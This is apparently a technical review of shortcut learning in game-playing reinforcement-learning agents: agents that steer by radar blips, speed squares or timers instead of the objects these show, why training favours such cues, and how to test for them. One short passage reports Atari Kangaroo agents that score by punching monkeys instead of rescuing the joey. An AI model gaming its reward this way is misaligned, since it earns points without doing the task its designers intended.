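# Shortcut reliance in game-playing agents: following an indicator instead of the object it shows

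## Game-playing agents and the indicators they see

A game-playing agent is a program that learns a video game by trial and error, using only the score as feedback. Many games display the same fact twice. For example, a game may show an enemy tank on the horizon and mark its position with a dot on a radar screen. An agent can earn a high score by responding only to the dot, a rule that machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. As long as the dot matches the tank's position, the agent's play can look exactly like that of an agent that tracks the tank itself. The difference appears when the two no longer match, for instance when the radar is removed or the dot is in the wrong place. Anyone who wants to trust such an agent outside its training game, or to cite its score as proof that it can recognise a tank, has to find out whether it uses the dot or the tank.

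### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, meaning everything the game passes to it at that moment, and picks an action, such as turning left or firing. After each action, the game returns a new observation and a reward, which in Atari games is normally the points just scored. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward.

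Methods differ in how they make the adjustment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common baseline, lets the agent play for a while, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted, and makes the better-than-predicted actions more likely. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each available action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. Either way the aim is a large expected sum of rewards,

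$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right],$$

where π is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ, commonly 0.99, makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones. The designer's wishes enter this formula only through R. No term in it records which part of the observation an action depended on.

Much of the evidence about shortcuts in games comes from Atari 2600 games, which researchers run through an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rewrite of 45 Atari games for fast training on graphics processors, describes the emulator as still the most-used benchmark in the field. The emulator produces the colour picture that a human player would see, 210 by 160 pixels, and accepts eighteen actions. Standard preprocessing then turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 84 by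 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it, so the network receives 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values at each step. Stacking is needed because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual set-up, in which training lasts 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's speed.

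Preprocessing keeps the on-screen indicators. Score digits, spare lives and radar appear unlabelled in the same grid as the tanks. But shrinking the frame loses detail, because it cuts both dimensions roughly in half, and a blip one or two pixels across can fade into its background. A radar that a person reads easily may be blurred in the network's input, so looking at the 84 by 84 frames is useful before theorising about what an agent does with them.

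Object-centric agents receive a list or mask of detected objects instead of pixels. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained such agents on only the x and y positions of moving objects in the last two frames. Their object list for the helicopter game Chopper Command still has separate entries for an enemy plane and its miniature on the map, as it does for the trucks and the player's own helicopter.

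### Four kinds of indicator

An indicator is a part of the observation that encodes the state of an object shown elsewhere. The most literal kind is a radar or mini-map inside the frame. In BattleZone, according to Gymnasium's *Battle Zone* documentation, the player looks out of a tank and earns points by destroying enemy vehicles, while a radar screen shows the enemies all around. In RoboTank, another first-person tank game, the player cannot find enemies at night or in fog without the radar.

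Chopper Command is a side-view game in which the player flies a helicopter above a convoy of trucks and shoots down enemy aircraft. Each enemy helicopter is worth 100 points and each jet 200, and the trucks that survive earn a bonus at the end of each wave. Activision's *Chopper Command* manual (1982) describes a "long range scanner" at the bottom of the screen, which shows the player as a black dot, the trucks as white blips along the lower edge, and the enemies as white blips above them. The scanner covers roughly five miles and the main screen about one, so at any moment objects in about four fifths of that territory appear only as blips. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark that puts multimodal language models into a multiplayer shooter, also has a mini-map, which the agent can switch on or off.

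Designers sometimes paint numerical information into the frame. In CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, the agent has to reach a coin. To play well, it needs information about its own velocity, which a single frame does not show. The developers therefore painted two small squares in the upper left corner, one for horizontal speed and one for vertical speed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that this gave the fastest learning. Stacked frames or a network with memory also worked, with somewhat weaker results on new levels. The squares are redundant for an agent that has stacked frames or memory, but they are the only source of velocity information for an agent that has neither. A later version of CoinRun has no squares, so anyone who moves an agent from the first version to the second removes its indicator, perhaps without noticing.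 JAXtari lets researchers add similar indicators through optional changes that print the car's speed and position in the racing game Enduro, and the player's coordinates in the platform game Kangaroo.

An indicator can also be a separate numerical input instead of part of the image. For example, an agent that steers a robot towards a doorway might receive a camera image and one number, the distance to the doorway. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a set-up with the same structure, in which an agent controls the muscles of a simulated body and receives both vision and proprioception, which is readings of the body's own state. Whenever the body is in view, the agent gets information about its posture from both inputs. This kind of indicator is the most convenient for experimenters because they can overwrite the number without changing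 the image. It also tends to be incomplete. Distance alone does not give direction, so an agent that used only the number would have to turn and check whether the distance fell.

The last kind of indicator is easy to miss because nobody designed it as a display. Another character's position may follow the object's closely enough to show where the object is, as the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball in Pong.

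### The problem stated exactly

Let z be the hidden state, such as the true position of an enemy tank in the game's memory. The game's program draws the tank from z and also draws the radar blip from z. Write v for the tank's appearance on the screen and r for the indicator:

$$v = f(z), \qquad r = g(z), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid v, r).$$

The policy receives v and r, along with the scenery and score digits that the notation leaves out, and chooses an action a. It never receives z, but the reward depends on z and a. For example, whether a shell hits the tank depends on where the tank is, regardless of which input the policy used to aim.

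Now take two policies. One, $\pi_v$, uses only v, and the other, $\pi_r$, uses only r. Suppose that in every state that occurs in play, they give the same probabilities to the same actions:

$$\pi_v(a \mid f(z)) = \pi_r(a \mid g(z)) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and all such } z.$$

The two policies then produce the same games with the same probabilities from the same starting position, so $J(\pi_v) = J(\pi_r)$. Neither more training nor a longer evaluation in the same game separates them. A policy that picks at random between the two rules at every step also earns the same score, so an agent may use a mix of both rules.

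The policies $\pi_v$ and $\pi_r$ act differently when the tank is drawn at one position, z, and the blip is drawn for another, z′, which never happens in the unaltered game. In that case, $\pi_v$ acts as if the tank were at z and $\pi_r$ as if it were at z′. Such a picture can be made because neither v nor r causes the other, so deleting the blip, for example, does not move the tank.

Real games meet the assumption of equal behaviour only roughly, because f and g discard different information. In Chopper Command, v is blank for every enemy beyond the edge of the main screen, and r is coarse everywhere. The score can therefore provide a little evidence about which source an agent uses. If an agent hunts tanks in RoboTank as well in thick fog as in clear daylight, it is very probably using the radar in the fog. But this doesn't show which source it uses in daylight, the more important case,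 when both are available.

An agent could also score a fair number of points in Chopper Command while barely tracking where any particular aircraft is, on the screen or on the radar. In the game's manual, designer Bob Whitehead advises players to wait at the left side of the screen and open fire as soon as the enemy appears, because truck convoys and enemy formations always travel from right to left. If an agent keeps its score after someone deletes the radar, it may be tracking the aircraft, or it may be using a strategy like this.

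### When following the indicator is a fault

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Some of the decision rules that solve the training examples also solve fresh examples from the same source. A shortcut is one of these rules that fails on examples that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or location, and testing it on fresh pictures with the same arrangement could not show which. When the positions were changed, it did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

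Testing an Atari agent in the game it trained on is like testing with those new pictures that keep the old arrangement. Blüml and colleagues say this practice, which is usual in the field, masks reliance on shortcuts. Some later definitions of a shortcut add a cause. The robotics paper *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines one as a correlation "easier to learn than the intended task rule". That may often be true, but it is a claim about training, and a tester can establish that an agent follows its radar without knowing why it learned to. For a tester, it is more useful to define a shortcut by behaviour, as a rule other than the intended one that works in training but fails when conditions change.

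It is hard to say which use of an indicator is "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". RoboTank's radar exists so that the player can find tanks at night and in fog, so a policy that uses it for this is playing as the designer meant. The CoinRun developers painted their squares so that the agent would use them. In the Chopper Command manual, Activision distinguishes between two uses of the scanner, which is "for estimating the positions of enemy aircraft and not for lining up shots". By that standard, the same policy could be right to turn towards a distant blip and wrong to aim by the blip once the aircraft is in plain view.

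Independence from the indicator is the wrong goal, because a policy can pass tests for shortcuts by ignoring an input. *PerturBot* (2026) gives an example from robot arms that follow instructions. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, a policy reached less often for a distracting object, but it found the object it was supposed to pick up in only 48% of cases, compared with 90% for a policy that kept the camera and had training designed to discourage shortcuts. An agent that ignored RoboTank's radar would likewise pass every test for radar reliance but would be nearly helpless in fog.

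Following an indicator instead of the object it shows is a fault only if the designer meant the policy to use the object in that situation, or if the agent will meet situations in which the indicator is missing or wrong. If the designer had no such intention and the agent will only ever play unaltered BattleZone, with a radar that is always right, it loses nothing by following the blips. It would be a mistake, however, to read its score as evidence that it recognises tanks.

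### Wrong goals and flawed rewards

Relying on an indicator is different from pursuing the wrong goal, though the two are easily confused. A CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal when it ran to the end of the level although researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. An agent that steers by radar may be pursuing the right tanks and using the radar only to locate them. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. If an experimenter puts a radar blip in the wrong place and the agent drives competently towards it, the agent could be described as misled about where the tank is or as pursuing blips, and its driving alone doesn't settle which description is right. For most practical purposes, being misled is the better working assumption in a game where blips have never earned a point by themselves.

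Following an indicator can also be confused with exploiting a flaw in the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys also scores, and an agent can settle into punching monkeys on the first floor. Such an agent may see everything correctly and be doing what the score rewards. The remedy is to change the scoring, and a JAXtari modification does this by subtracting points for each punch at a monkey. There is no comparable fix for a policy that follows the radar, because it earns its points from real tanks, and the reward can be exactly what the designer wanted.

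## Why training can settle on the indicator

When a radar is always right, the score doesn't determine whether a policy learns to track tanks or blips. That depends on how the game draws each of them, how the network processes them and, to some extent, luck. A policy is more likely to depend on the indicator if the indicator almost always matches the object in training, is the stronger or cleaner signal, translates more directly into an action, or also covers objects that are off the screen. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can set a correlation in labelled pictures to any value, which is hard to do in a game. There is less evidence from agents, but most of it supports the same conclusions.

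### Agreement during training

If a radar were wrong in one state out of ten, a policy that followed it would lose points in those states, and training would push the policy towards relying on the tanks instead. When the game draws the radar from its own memory, the radar is never wrong, apart from rounding, so training does not push the policy away from it.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how much disagreement between a cue and the correct answer is needed to make a difference. They added textures to handwritten digits and varied how often the texture matched the digit, which with ten digits would happen 10% of the time by chance. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each of ten fixed image representations and tested it on pictures whose texture belonged to a different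 digit.

| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy when they still match | Correct digit when they conflict | Follows the texture when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Most of the collapse happens between 75% and 100% agreement, so even occasional disagreement protects the classifier a good deal. But full agreement doesn't make a shortcut certain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that a cue attached to every question of one type led language models to make needless tool calls only when they had learned to use the tool well.

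When Park and colleagues degraded the images but left the texture perfectly predictive, the classifiers still named the right digit in only 3.8% of conflicts. In a second experiment, networks trained on photographs with a texture that predicted the label only at chance got 30.5% of conflicts right, but a single pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive was enough to cut this to 4.7%. An agent trained first with an unreliable radar and then with a perfect one could plausibly come to rely on the radar in the same way, though the experiment didn't test agents.

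A character that follows an object matches its position less closely than a radar does. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measures the correlation between the computer opponent's height and the ball's height in Pong by comparing the two every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play. A trained agent visits different states than random play does. The correlation in its own games shapes its policy, mainly in the states where its next action affects the score.

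*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) varies how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball in a custom version of Pong. One hand-written opponent always tracks the ball. The other tracks the ball only while it approaches, and moves up or down at random while the ball travels away. Agents trained against the constant tracker played much better in training, often winning with the full 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. But they appeared to generalise poorly, which the paper attributes to their using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. This evidence is only suggestive, because a constant tracker is also more predictable, and an agent could exploit that without using the paddle to find the ball.

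### A stronger signal: the first worked example

Perfect agreement leaves the choice open, and the mechanics of training then make it. The smallest case has one number to estimate, z, the horizontal position of a tank relative to the centre of the screen. The network receives z itself (the object) and 3z (the indicator, the same information at three times the strength). Its output is a weighted sum, and the target is z:

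$$\hat{y} = w_1 z + w_2 (3z), \qquad e = \hat{y} - z = (w_1 + 3w_2 - 1)\,z.$$

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. With step size η the moves are

$$\Delta w_1 = -\eta\, e\, z, \qquad \Delta w_2 = -3\eta\, e\, z.$$

The indicator's weight always changes three times as much as the object's. If both start at zero, then $w_2 = 3w_1$ throughout training. The error reaches zero when $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, so training ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The object then contributes 0.1z to the output and the indicator contributes 0.3 × 3z = 0.9z, or 90%. The indicator contributes nine times as much as the object because its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large. In general, an indicator k times as strong as the object contributes k²/(1 + k²) of the output.

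This network is perfect in training. But if the tank is at +10 and the indicator is drawn as if the tank were at −10, the output is 1 − 9 = −8, and the agent turns the wrong way.

Any pair of weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ would also have given zero error, including (1, 0), which ignores the indicator. Gradient descent ended at (0.1, 0.3) because it started from zero, and from there it finds the solution with the smallest weights. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) discusses this known property. If gradient descent started at (0.5, 0), it would end at (0.55, 0.15), and the indicator's share would be only 45%. If it started at (1, 0), it would never move, because there would be no error to correct. So the starting weights, which are random in practice, can affect what the agent relies on.

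The nearest practical equivalent is an agent that receives an image and a separate number. If brightness values run from 0 to 1 and a distance reading runs from 0 to 160, the designer has built in a large k, probably unintentionally.

Real networks are nonlinear, and features in real data are rarely exact copies of each other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with two features and varied the strength of each. Networks could come to rely on the worse predictor if it was amplified enough. For example, they relied too much on a feature that was right 85% of the time when it was 64 times as strong as one that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks showed more of this bias.

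Linear models showed hardly any, unlike the linear example above, because the two features sometimes disagreed in their data. This meant there was a single best way to weight the features, and a linear model could find it whatever their scale. In the example, the features never disagree, so every weighting on the line is equally good and scale determines which one the model learns.

The same team drew the two features as a circle and a square and encoded the information in their colours. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle was less reliable. Size should therefore make a network less likely to rely on a radar blip when the tank is close and looks much larger than the blip. This effect is much weaker when the tank is on the horizon.

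### A cleaner signal: the second worked example

Heavy reliance on an indicator can also be the right answer. Suppose that z varies from state to state with variance 1 around a mean of zero. The network gets two noisy readings of it, one from the object's picture with noise variance 1, and one from the indicator with noise variance 0.01. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best estimate weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

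$$\hat{z} = \frac{1 \cdot x_{\text{object}} + 100 \cdot x_{\text{indicator}}}{1 + 1 + 100} \approx 0.01\,x_{\text{object}} + 0.98\,x_{\text{indicator}}.$$

The first 1 in the denominator is the precision of the prior on z, before either reading is taken into account. A game draws its tanks without random error, so the noise represents everything that stops the network from reading a position exactly, such as lost detail, overlapping figures and a half-learned tank detector.

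This estimator has an average squared error of 1/102, or about 0.0098. Ignoring the tank would raise the error only to 1/101, or about 0.0099, while ignoring the radar would raise it to 0.5. Training therefore offers almost no reward for looking at the tank once the policy can read the radar. A careful human player with the same two readings would also rely mostly on the radar.

Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance on a shortcut beyond that of an ideal classifier as bias, because some reliance is statistically optimal when two features are correlated. A tester who finds that an agent's aim depends 98% on its radar has learned how the agent will behave if the radar breaks, but hasn't yet found anything wrong with the training.

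The two examples call for different responses. In the first, training reached one of many equally good solutions, and rescaling the inputs would have changed which one. In the second, the indicator-heavy solution is the best one for the training game. Rescaling would not change that, so the designer would have to make the indicator less dependable in training, for instance by hiding it at random (channel dropout).

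### How one learned feature slows another

The first example also shows why a policy that learns the indicator early may never learn to rely on the object. Each update to $w_1$ is proportional to the remaining error, and with the indicator present, that error is gone by the time $w_1$ reaches 0.1. Learning then stops, although $w_1$ would have climbed to 1 if the object were the only input.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified set-up, one feature appears in every training example and a second appears in only some. Once the network has learned the frequent feature, too little error remains for it to learn the rarer one. This resembles a radar game, where every enemy has a blip but only some enemies are in view.

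In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between categories. Under this loss, each example pushes the network's output by one minus the probability that the network already assigns to the correct answer. The push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99, whichever feature produced the confidence. For a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled, they proved that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

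The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but similar arithmetic applies. Take a policy that turns left with probability p and right otherwise, and let $Q_{\text{left}}$ and $Q_{\text{right}}$ be the expected reward after each. The average push towards turning left is

$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}}).$$

Once the radar alone has brought p from 0.5 to 0.99, the push from training is about 25 times weaker, including any push to learn from the picture of the tank.

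Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the answer in 80% or 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while the same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. When the researchers added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from growing so confident on colour alone, the test score rose to 68.4%, so the digit shapes could be learned from the coloured images.

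Starvation explains only part of the 23.7%. The experiment deliberately mislabels a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time, less often than colour. Much of the network's reliance on colour was therefore correct inference, as in the second worked example.

Starvation is not always harmful. If the features that the network learns first still hold in the test, neglecting the others protects it from fitting accidents of the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can reach zero error by learning the arrows, so training does not require it to learn chess. This does no harm as long as the arrows are there.

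In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks whose training data mostly contain the shortcut. They confirmed that such networks learn the shortcut first. But the shortcut kept a larger influence on the output even after training had converged and under the kind of penalty that worked on the coloured digits. So starvation is not the only cause, and in their analysis the other is the spread of the examples within each group. In one of their image sets, the shortcut was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner, which 95% of one class had and only 5% of the other. The patch is about as close as a classification task comes to a radar blip, and the features that the network learned fastest focused on it.

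In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second goal. Afterwards they had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young say this is consistent with starvation, although they trained only one agent for each sequence of goals and list other possible mechanisms. For indicators, the result suggests that the order of learning matters. An agent that already steers well by radar may learn little about tanks from further training.

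A network that follows the indicator may or may not still represent the object. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into an early part that extracts features from the image and a later part that chooses actions. If the early part keeps only the misleading features, retraining the later part cannot repair the policy. If it keeps the useful features along with unnecessary ones, retraining the later part can be enough. Two agents that both follow the radar could differ in this way, and the one that keeps only the misleading features would need much more work to fix.

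### Simpler routes to an action, and objects off the screen

In a first-person tank game, a blip on the left of the radar means the enemy is on the left, whatever its distance. Recognizing the enemy tank on screen takes more processing, because its image changes size and outline as it moves and turns. Hermann and colleagues count this as a second form of availability, in which a feature is less available if the network has to undo several layers of transformation to recover it.

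A policy can learn less from images when it also receives a much simpler input. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies to imitate demonstrations, some using only camera images and others using images plus seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The policies given the numbers performed 15.8% worse. When the gripper closes, a few pixels change in the image, while one of the numbers changes clearly. Training therefore reduces error fastest by using the numbers, and the visual part of the network learns less.

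To find out when this mattered, the team let a camera-only policy perform an assembly task and switched to the combined policy for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference during steady movements, but performance dropped noticeably when the arm had to locate its target. The comparison with a radar is limited because this was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, and because the gripper's numbers don't show where the target is. A radar does, so a policy that follows it can stay competent as long as the radar works.

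Coverage is the condition most specific to games. In Chopper Command, a policy that heads for aircraft beyond the edge of the main screen has to learn to read the scanner's blips. It can still use the blips when an aircraft comes into view, so, by starvation, it has little left to gain from learning what the aircraft itself looks like. This is an inference from the mechanisms above, and it has a limit because blips are coarse. If hitting an aircraft takes more precision than the scanner gives, some error remains, and training can still teach the policy to recognize the aircraft on the main screen.

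Song and colleagues note that large-scale agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II received internal maps of object positions instead of the picture that human players see. These agents therefore had no on-screen indicator to follow in place of the object it shows.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

An agent can also learn to rely on part of the display that doesn't represent any object. In earlier work, Song and colleagues coined the term "observational overfitting" for an agent's dependence on features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. Their example is Sonic the Hedgehog, in which agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving to the right. Maps of what influenced the agents' decisions highlighted the timer in the corner. Because the levels play out the same way each time, the timer shows roughly how far along the agent should be, and the agent can use it to learn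 what to do at each moment.

The follow-up experiments gave stronger evidence than the maps. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where repeated runs typically differed by about 40. That is a real gain of around 10%, but it leaves most of the drop from 5,000 unexplained. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which, like the scoreboard, change as the agent advances.

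The paper's theoretical model has the same structure as the first worked example. With a single training level, the agent can solve the task by relying on the useful and useless parts of the observation in any proportion. In the simplest version of the model, gradient descent provably cannot remove the reliance on the useless part. Adding more irrelevant dimensions to the observation worsened performance on new levels.

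### Colour, shape and the luck of the seed

If many solutions are equally good in training, agents trained in the same way should sometimes end up with different ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using over 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. They wanted to explain an earlier result, in which agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. The agents seemed to follow colour more than shape. Colour and shape belong to one object, so neither is an indicator in the radar sense, but the agents faced the same kind of choice between two cues that had always coincided in training.

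The researchers built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Each agent then played 1,000 unseen mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line.

Computers store yellow as red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel of the image. Only an agent that used the green channel would treat the green line as a goal. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between those that preferred red lines and those that preferred green, and this preference accounted for about half of the variation in their original choice between gem and line (R² = 0.56). Their apparent preference for colour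 or shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel that changed with the seed. In another batch of 512 agents, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour to their agents. Their objects, colours and image size differed from those in the other study, and the two studies together give no reason to expect a fixed ranking of cues. The maze results are a good reason to train several agents when testing a radar game, because one agent following the tank doesn't show that the next one will.

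### Objects that vanish when the image shrinks

The original maze experiment also had a problem with image resolution. The program drew each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank it to 64 by 64 before the agent saw it, which left each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random levels and found that the line disappeared completely in about half of them, and the gem in about 20%. When the line is missing from the agent's input, going to the gem doesn't show that the agent prefers the gem to the line.

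An object that a person can easily see may be faint or missing in the agent's input. Atari preprocessing shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, each covering about 4.8 pixels of the original. A single bright pixel keeps about a fifth of its contrast if the program averages those pixels, and can vanish if the program samples them. When the object is lost this way but the indicator remains visible, the agent can only rely on the indicator, even though the object is on the original screen.

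Researchers can easily check whether the object and the indicator are visible in the agent's input. For each one, they draw the same frame with and without it, run both versions through the agent's preprocessing, and count the pixels that differ. If deleting a distant tank changes no pixels in the preprocessed frame, the agent cannot be using that tank's picture in that frame.

### Applying the conditions to particular games

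The conditions can pull in different directions within one game, as these four cases show.

| Indicator | Agreement in training | Strength and simplicity | What the indicator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleZone radar | Exact, apart from rounding | Small blips, but they give direction directly | Enemies outside the forward view |
| Chopper Command scanner | Exact, apart from rounding | Very small blips that may fade in the shrunken frame | Aircraft in about four fifths of its territory |
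| CoinRun speed squares | Exact | Fixed place, one value each | Nothing, if the agent has stacked frames |
| Opponent's paddle in Pong | High but imperfect | Larger than the ball | Little, unless the ball is hard to see |

Agents seem most likely to rely on the indicator in BattleZone, at least for turning towards enemies. Chopper Command is harder to predict, because its scanner covers the most extra territory but may also be the hardest to read after the image is shrunk. In Pong, the paddle's size makes an agent more likely to rely on it, but its imperfect agreement with the ball makes that less likely, and we can't tell from these conditions alone which matters more.

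## Building the test: remove the object, remove the indicator, set them in conflict

A tester can't tell from the score in an unaltered game whether an agent follows the tank or the blip, so they have to change the picture and see how the agent's behaviour changes. The agent's weights stay fixed, because further training would let it adapt. The tester lists everything in the observation that could reveal where the target object is, chooses what to remove or move, makes those changes, and checks that nothing else changed. Checking is the hardest part because a game's program ties together an enemy's image, its blip, the points for shooting it and the danger it poses, so an edit that looks simple can change all of them at once.

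### Listing the candidates

A tester who thinks only of the radar may overlook the cue the agent uses. To find on-screen indicators, the tester can save the game, change the enemy's position in memory, and compare the pictures before and after. Any pixel that changes outside the enemy's own outline belongs to a candidate indicator. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes a script that helps with this for Atari games. The user pauses the game, types a new value for one memory cell, looks at what changed, and can save a snapshot for later.

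This comparison misses characters that follow the object with a delay, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. To find those, the tester can log the positions of all objects while the trained agent plays and look for ones that correlate with the target's position. *OCAtari* (Delfosse et al.) provides object lists with these positions for each frame. The list of possible indicators should also include regular patterns in the game. In Chopper Command, enemy formations always travel from right to left, so an agent can partly predict where the next aircraft will appear even with a blank radar.

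### Four conditions and four policies

The basic design has four conditions: both object and indicator present, the object hidden, the indicator hidden, and the two in conflict, with the indicator showing a different position from the object's. The table gives the expected behaviour of four policies when the object would normally be in view.

| Policy | Both present | Object hidden | Indicator hidden | In conflict |
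|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the indicator | Finds the target | Finds the target | Loses it | Goes where the indicator points |
| Uses only the object | Finds the target | Loses it | Finds the target | Goes to the object |
| Can use either | Finds the target | Finds the target | Finds the target | Shows which one takes priority, or goes somewhere in between |
| Needs both | Finds the target | Loses it | Loses it | Usually fails, in a way that depends on how it combines them |

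An agent that needs both the object and the indicator might take the direction to a doorway from a camera image and the distance from a number. If the number is wrong, the agent heads in the right direction but stops in the wrong place.

Removing only the radar can't show that an agent ignores the radar. A policy that can use either source will keep playing well without the radar, but may follow it whenever it is there. Likewise, removing only the tank can't show that the agent ignores the tank. Running the two removals separately identifies a policy that can manage with either source, but doesn't show which source it follows in the ordinary game, where both are available.

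An agent that uses neither the object nor the indicator will also keep playing well when either one is removed. The wait-and-fire strategy from the Chopper Command manual, for example, could still work with much of the screen hidden. It is therefore worth adding a run that hides both the object and the indicator. An agent that can use either will then lose the target, while one that relies on a fixed habit, or on a cue the tester didn't list, will play much as before.

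### What the conflict test adds

The linear network from the first worked example shows how much the removals can miss. Its output was 0.1 times the tank's position plus 0.9 times the position shown by the indicator. Suppose that the agent turns right when the output is positive and left when it is negative, and that a missing reading enters the network as zero. With the tank at +10:

| Condition | Output | Turn |
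|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 + 9 = 10 | Right (correct) |
| Tank hidden | 0 + 9 = 9 | Right (correct) |
| Indicator hidden | 1 + 0 = 1 | Right (correct) |
| Indicator moved to −10 | 1 − 9 = −8 | Left (wrong) |

The agent turns correctly with either the tank or the indicator removed, so only the conflict test shows that it gives the indicator nine times as much weight as the tank.

A series of smaller conflicts can show how heavily the agent relies on the indicator, whereas a single large one shows only whether the agent follows it. If the tank stays at +10 while the indicator shows position r, the output is 1 + 0.9r, so this agent starts turning the wrong way once r falls below about −1.1. An agent that weighted the two equally wouldn't do so until r fell below −10. In this simple model, the ratio of the indicator's weight to the tank's is the tank's position divided by the size of r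 at the switch, 10/1.1, or about 9. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, but the displacement at which its decision flips still gives a rough idea of how much it relies on the indicator.

The tester should also choose positions where an agent that averages the two locations would act differently from one that follows only the tank or only the blip. If the tank is far to the left and the blip far to the right, the averaging agent drives straight ahead. If both are on the left at different distances, all three agents turn left and the test can't distinguish them.

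### Ways to make the changes

In the notation introduced earlier, the game draws the object as v = f(z) and the indicator as r = g(z), both from the hidden state z. Changing z to z′ moves both pictures together:

$$(f(z), g(z)) \;\to\; (f(z'), g(z')).$$

Changing z produces another ordinary game state, with no conflict. A conflict test requires the pair (f(z), g(z′)), so the tester must change how the game draws one of the two without changing z. The reward then still depends on the enemy's true position. The available methods differ mainly in whether they change z or the drawing.

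| Method | Agents it suits | Points and danger | Can it create a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting over pixels | Pixel agents, any game | Unchanged | Yes, by redrawing the blip elsewhere |
| Editing console memory (HackAtari) | Pixel or object-centric agents, original Atari games | Often change | Only if the game stores the two separately |
| Editing game code or the renderer (JAXtari) | Agents trained in JAXtari | The tester decides | Yes |
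| Editing the object list | Object-centric agents | Unchanged | Yes, by changing one entry's coordinates |

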